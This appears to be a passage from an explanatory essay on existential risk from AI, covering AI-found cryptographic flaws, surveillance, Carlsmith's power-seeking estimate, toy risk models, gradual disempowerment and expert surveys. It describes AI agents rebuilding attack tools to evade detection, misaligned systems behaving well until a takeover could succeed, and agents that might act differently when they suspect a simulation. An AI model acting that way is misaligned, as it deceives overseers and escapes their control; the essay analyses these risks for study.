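The AI model that found a weakness in HAWK may have brought the discovery forward only slightly. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. A human reached similar results later the same week. But AI's ability to find cryptographic weaknesses is not limited to HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) describes a benchmark on which each of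 five models broke between six and 12 full-strength encryption schemes.

Checking a discovery can take longer than making it. Claude took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Anthropic also says that the people who repair software are already struggling to keep up with the flaws that models discover. An attacker has less to check, because an attack on a real system either succeeds or fails. In one espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted, AI agents rebuilt the attackers' tools whenever security products began to recognise them, so defenders gained much less from each detection.

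Defenders have an important advantage if they get the best AI first, because they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a model that could find them. But copying a model, unlike building another nuclear weapon, costs almost nothing. The defenders' head start ends if someone steals their model or publishes an equally good one, so they benefit most if they use it quickly.

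The balance also depends on the technology. Programmers can send a fix for a software flaw to millions of computers overnight. But even if AI designed a perfect vaccine within an hour of an outbreak, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and distribute it to billions while the disease spread. The same advance in AI might therefore make software safer and biotechnology more dangerous.

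### Surveillance and concentrated power

Bostrom considers how the world could protect itself if a weapon became easy enough for anyone to make. In one example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" round their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers when someone seems to be making a weapon. Past secret police forces could watch only as many people as their staff and informers could follow. AI could remove that limit, which would be necessary if any home could hide a weapon that might devastate civilisation.

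Bostrom acknowledges that this surveillance would be dangerous. A government that could detect anyone building a weapon could also detect anyone planning a protest, so dissidents could not organise against it. If it became tyrannical, it might last forever, which would be an existential catastrophe by the definition used here. The surveillance could therefore be worse than the attack it was meant to prevent, since humanity might have recovered from the attack.

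The trade-off between misalignment and misuse also applies to this guardian. An AI strong enough to stop any terrorist anywhere could also stop anyone from resisting the people who controlled it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power. If nobody controlled the guardian, humanity would depend on it having the right goals and would have little chance to correct them. If several states shared control and each had a veto, one of them could use its veto to protect its own weapons programme.

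Protection may not require total surveillance when a weapon depends on something scarce. Inspectors can keep track of nuclear material without watching everyone's home, because few places can produce it. AI could make such inspections more thorough, and could perhaps report only whether a site had broken the rules. It makes sense to look for such bottlenecks before accepting total surveillance, but inspecting them offers little help against technologies that don't depend on anything scarce.

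### Would a self-interested agent protect us?

A highly capable agent might guard against dual-use technology even if it cared nothing for people. A nuclear war would destroy data centres, power stations and factories, so an agent that depended on them, such as a paperclip maximiser, would have reason to prevent one. In this case, its interests and ours would coincide.

An engineered disease is different, because it can't infect software. It would threaten the agent only through the people who maintain its hardware, and Neyer thinks an AI would depend on them for a long time. Suppose the agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal, but a severe pandemic would reduce that by 40 units because its engineers would die. If the chance of such a pandemic is 5%, preventing it is worth 0.05 × 40 = 2 units to the agent. Once robots can do nearly all the engineers' work, a pandemic might reduce the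 total by only 0.1 units, and preventing it would be worth just 0.005. The agent's reason to protect people would then be 400 times weaker, although the disease would be just as deadly.

Even while the agent needed the engineers, it might find a way to protect itself that took fewer resources than preventing the pandemic. Suppose prevention would take 1.5 units. The agent could instead use 0.5 units on spare parts and a sealed site with enough staff to keep the agent running, which would cut its loss in a pandemic from 40 units to 1. Its average total loss would then be 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.55 units, so it would build the site and leave everyone outside at risk. A more capable agent would be better at finding such plans.

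If the agent did decide to stop the pandemic at its source, nothing in its goal would make it respect the people it was watching. It might close every biology laboratory, including those working on cures, if that was easier than telling safe research from dangerous research.

A self-interested agent's priorities would also differ from ours. Some of the technologies that most threatened it would be ones people could use to control it, such as a rival AI or tools for breaking into its computers. These are dual-use too, and the agent would try to keep them away from criminals and from anyone who might need them to stop it.

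## Does greater capability raise or lower existential risk overall?

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes and might protect people from other technologies, but it can do more harm if it has a bad goal or a bad user. Whether greater capability raises or lowers existential risk overall depends on the balance of these effects. Researchers usually start by breaking a catastrophe into steps and estimating how likely each step is.

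### A chain of six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who wrote it while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. The systems also make plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith estimated how likely each of six premises was to be true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were:

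| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
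| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives a risk of about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021, since companies compete to sell agents that plan, and an AI model has found a weakness in HAWK that experts missed. If we treat both as certain and keep the other four figures, the risk is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. The other figures might have to change too. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise took into account that researchers might have 50 years to make progress, and they will have much less time if such systems arrive decades early. Thorstad, who doubts that training would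 produce goals so far from the intended ones, would presumably choose lower figures.

### What multiplying can hide

Carlsmith warns that a chain like this can mislead in several ways. One is that people may not take the earlier premises seriously enough when they estimate the later ones. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of missing a system's bad goal and a 50% chance of failing to stop the system afterwards. Both failures happen 25% of the time if they are independent, but they could happen together 50% of the time if the same carelessness causes both. Someone who estimates the chance of the second failure without really imagining that the first has happened will set it too low.

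The result can also depend on how many premises the chain has, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each give 53%. If someone splits each premise in two and still says 90% every time, the result falls to 28%, although nothing about the world has changed. Carlsmith therefore redid the estimate with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to the original six by then. But using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

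A chain of premises also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because such a system could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and the figure excludes misuse. Three independent routes with a 5% risk each would give about a 14% chance of at least one disaster.

Some readers thought the approach made the risk look too small. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one pointed out that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that we should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that took five steps, each with a 90% chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded, we would have only a 59% chance of getting there.

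*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also starts from survival and examines four ways humanity might avoid destruction. In two of them, AI stops improving before it becomes too dangerous. Only one of the four has to come true, so the risk is the chance that they all fail. If they are independent, we can multiply their chances of failure, which gives a risk of about 6% if each has a 50% chance of saving us and about 66% if each has a 10% chance. The choice of framing may well change people's estimates of the risk, though not the risk itself.

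### Which steps does capability affect?

Greater capability makes Carlsmith's first premise more likely almost by definition. It also strengthens the second, because developers can earn more from a more useful system. Its effect on the third is unclear, because a very capable system could help researchers with alignment but could also deceive them more effectively.

Greater capability could make the fourth step less likely at first and more likely later. An agent with good judgement won't try to seize power while it would probably fail, so Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system might behave well long after its release. That would spare people some harm but also remove some of the early failures that might have warned them. The fifth step depends on how far AI outpaces the means people and other AI systems have to stop it. The sixth depends mostly on what the AI would do with its power.

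A very simple model shows how these effects could add up. The numbers are invented, and serve only as an illustration:

risk = accident + (harmful goal × attempt × success)

"Accident" is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by mistake. "Harmful goal" is the chance that it has a goal that such a catastrophe would serve, "attempt" is the chance that it then tries to bring one about, and "success" is the chance that the attempt works. The model treats accidents and deliberate attempts as separate outcomes, so their probabilities can be added.

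| | Less capable AI | More capable AI, goals improve quickly | More capable AI, goals improve slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Harmful goal | 20% | 1% | 15% |
| Attempt | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Success | 1% | 60% | 60% |
| Total risk | 1.02% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

In the last two columns, the more capable AI causes fewer accidents but is much more likely to attempt a takeover if it has a harmful goal, and much more likely to succeed. Total risk falls by half if developers get much better at giving AI good goals, and more than quadruples if they get only slightly better. With these numbers, greater capability lowers total risk only if the chance of a harmful goal falls from 20% to below about 2.7%.

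Whether greater capability lowers the overall risk depends largely on how much of the initial risk comes from accidents. In this example, accidents account for nearly all the risk from the less capable AI, so reducing them can lower the total. Without accidents, the more capable AI would pose less risk only if its chance of having a harmful goal were below 0.07%, because with such a goal it would be 300 times as likely as the less capable AI to attempt to end humanity and succeed. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors on hard tasks are often inconsistent, which is some reason to expect accidents but doesn't show that many of them could end humanity.

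In this model, better judgement without greater power would lower the risk, since an AI with only a 1% chance of success would usually have little reason to try.

The model treats AI as a single system, though there may be many. If 100 independently trained systems each had a 1% chance of having a harmful goal, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Copies of one system would be more likely to be all safe or all dangerous. A fuller model would also include misuse and the protection AI might give us against other technologies.

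### Could safety work make things worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, argue that some attempts to make AI safer could backfire. They compare AI to a rock climber who is bound to fall at some point, and who asks a bystander for chalk while still near the ground. With a better grip, the climber falls later and from a greater height. Applied to AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

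1. AI is going to fail disastrously at some point.
2. We should expect its first disaster to do more damage if AI has become stronger by then.
3. Safety work postpones that disaster, which gives AI time to become stronger.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.
5. Therefore, we shouldn't do the safety work.

Suppose that without safety work, the first disaster comes next year and kills 10,000 people. With safety work, it comes in ten years and kills 100 million. Safety work might instead prevent the disaster altogether, but it would need a better than 99.99% chance of doing so to bring expected deaths below 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety work could become so reliable, because it depends on fallible people and because preventing damage takes much more precision than causing it. They make similar points against plans to limit the damage once a disaster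 has begun.

A better reply is that later disasters matter too. If an AI disaster kills 10,000 people next year, another may still kill 100 million in ten years. Skipping the safety work would then save lives only if the early disaster made the later one less likely. Cutting the chance of the later disaster by more than 1 in 10,000 would be enough to outweigh the early deaths. But safety work may cut that chance too, so we need to know whether it would do so by more than the early disaster would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning also applies to each later disaster. They add that if AI looked safe, investors might put more money into it and so bring the worst disaster forward.

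A small disaster seems unlikely to lead people to act. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a fantasy that a big enough shock would make the world respond sensibly. They think people might barely react or react in a way that backfires, and compare this to the poor handling of the COVID pandemic.

The argument is also weaker against some kinds of safety work than others. In an online discussion, a reader objected that *AI Safety* overlooks proposals to pause or halt AI development. The objection is a good one because a pause postpones disaster without letting AI grow stronger. The second premise may also have a limit. If nothing could be worse than everyone dying, then once AI can cause that, postponing the disaster mainly gives people more years to live. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that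 there is a maximum harm, because AI could also enslave and torture people.

The argument is more convincing about techniques that lead companies to release AI they would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will release a system if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. A technique that cuts the risk from 18% to 9% would then raise the actual danger from nothing to 9%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the related conclusion that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers have reason to take bigger risks than is good for humanity.

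### Disaster without a power-seeking AI

Carlsmith's chain concerns AI that seeks power, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) considers several other ways a disaster could begin. A malicious person might misuse AI, an organisation might be careless, or competing companies might release unsafe systems. In most of the paper's scenarios, the harm must then spread widely, people must fail to stop it, and the survivors must be unable to recover.

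Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence. A financial collapse or a regional war would not kill everyone, because people live in many places and in very different conditions. Anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain why none of them would survive. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat extinction separately from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence, and they give no probability for any of the three.

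It describes the problem of growing capability as a gap:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control

Capacity for control is people's ability to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt what AI does. Suppose we could measure capability and control on one scale, and that capability rose from 50 to 70 while control rose from 80 to 90. The gap, capability minus control, would go from −30 to −20, so capability would be catching up but still be lower than control. Nobody has such a scale, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, so we can't use the formula to determine when AI becomes unsafe.

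Humanity could permanently lose influence without a sudden disaster. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity slowly loses control over large systems that it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises one argument for how this could happen. States and economies currently need people's work, thought and consent, so people can influence them by striking, voting or shopping elsewhere. These methods may stop working if AI can replace what people provide.

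Humanity could lose its influence even if no AI sought power and the chance of a harmful goal in the simple model were zero. A company might let AI choose its suppliers because its rivals do, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. If a society handed over 5% of its remaining decisions to AI each year, people would be making only about 8% of them after 50 years, though no single year's change would look alarming. Better and more trustworthy AI might even increase this risk, because people would have more reason to rely on it.

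Delegation alone is not a catastrophe, because people may keep the right to take decisions back, along with the skills and institutions needed to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki count the loss of control as existential only if it is permanent and no realistic way back remains, which would be hard to tell in advance. Carlsmith adds that sharing power with AI might turn out to be right for humanity, provided that people choose it knowingly.

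### When would superintelligence be worth the risk?

Avoiding superintelligence also leads to deaths that it might have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy if the probability of failure, x, satisfies:

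(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

Bostrom then asks whether to wait while researchers make AI safer. In a simplified calculation, people have 40 years of life left on average, so roughly 2.5% die during each year of waiting and miss the benefits. If a year of research cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 85%. This is a relative gain of about 6%, which exceeds the 2.5% loss, so waiting is worthwhile. If the research cuts the risk only to 19%, the gain is about 1.3%, and people do better to go ahead.

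In many of Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers would probably make the fastest progress on safety during this pause, because they could study the actual system. Bostrom also recommends basing the length of the pause on the results of safety tests, and he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

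These calculations consider only people alive now, and Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. Suppose waiting 50 years would cut existential risk from 20% to 1%. Launching now would give people today 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years on average. Waiting would give them a little over 400, because most of them would die before the launch. People who care only about their own lifespans should therefore want to launch now, even though waiting would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 99%.

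Average life expectancy may be the wrong measure even if we count only people alive now. One online critic points out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which Häggström finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

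### What do experts expect?

The Saeri and colleagues study, published in June 2026, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe within five years, first if organisations and governments did nothing new about AI risks and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions:

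| Risk | Nothing new | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The average estimate without new precautions was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with precautions, it was at least 5% for every risk.

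A "catastrophe" in the study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion by the figure Carlsmith uses, so a purely financial loss on that scale would qualify. The 24 figures also can't be added together, because one event could belong to several categories.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, but for much worse events. Saeri and colleagues cite one in which forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Tournament estimates for the period to 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% under stricter definitions of a catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Differences in definition explain much of the gap between these estimates and the Delphi results.

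Estimates may also depend partly on who answers. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Carlsmith admits to a similar problem, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are also worried. But forecasters with good records may lack the technical knowledge to tell one AI risk from another, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

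Individual estimates are also unstable. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Averaging over many experts smooths out such swings, but it won't remove an error that most of them share. These numbers are reasonable evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they are far too rough to show whether a particular gain in capability would raise the risk from, say, 4% to 5%.

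### Can anyone test a claim about extinction?

Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was right. Someone who starts out finding a 20% estimate and a 0.2% estimate equally believable should, after five safe years, still give the 20% estimate a 44% chance of being the better one. If humanity did die out, nobody would be left to check the forecasts, much as AIXI can't learn from its own death.

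Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that nobody should test whether AI would cause extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't. Even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. They therefore ask what a theoretical model would need to test one version of the extinction claim, that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it to the extreme.

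They compare this to a debate about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model can be quite inaccurate and still help to settle the question, as long as it includes the Moon's motion. Similarly, a model of the extinction argument has to let the agent take apart almost anything in its world and include something that represents human extinction. It can't just give the agent two buttons marked "help" and "harm", because the argument is partly about how hard those are to define. It also has to include at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents the AI can influence or copies it can make of itself.

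A rigorous proof would also require experts to work out the agent's best strategy. The real world is far too complicated for that, and models simple enough to solve tend to leave out the features the argument depends on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could prove what their agent would do because its universe was just rows of cells, with nobody in it to resist. The simple risk model with its accident rate and harmful goals is even less useful here, because it assumes the chance of a harmful goal and so can't be used to test whether the extinction argument is right. Kovarik and colleagues take no side on whether AI would cause extinction, but they conclude that current scientific methods might not be able to detect the danger if it exists.

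*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a post by the AI company Mechanize, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables and offering no theory that data could refute. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is almost certain of doom. But it doesn't show that the danger is small, because a prediction that superintelligence will be safe is just as hard to test before someone builds it.

Researchers can test some of the steps. For example, they could place agents in simulations where breaking the rules would help with a task, and vary the chance that breaking them works from 10% to 90%. If more capable agents broke the rules more often as their chances improved, that would be evidence that good behaviour in weak positions doesn't carry over to strong ones. If they kept to the rules at every level, the estimate for "attempt" in the simple model should probably be lower. The results would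 be hard to interpret if an agent suspected it was in a simulation, and even a clear result wouldn't show how a far more capable agent would behave if it could really defeat us.
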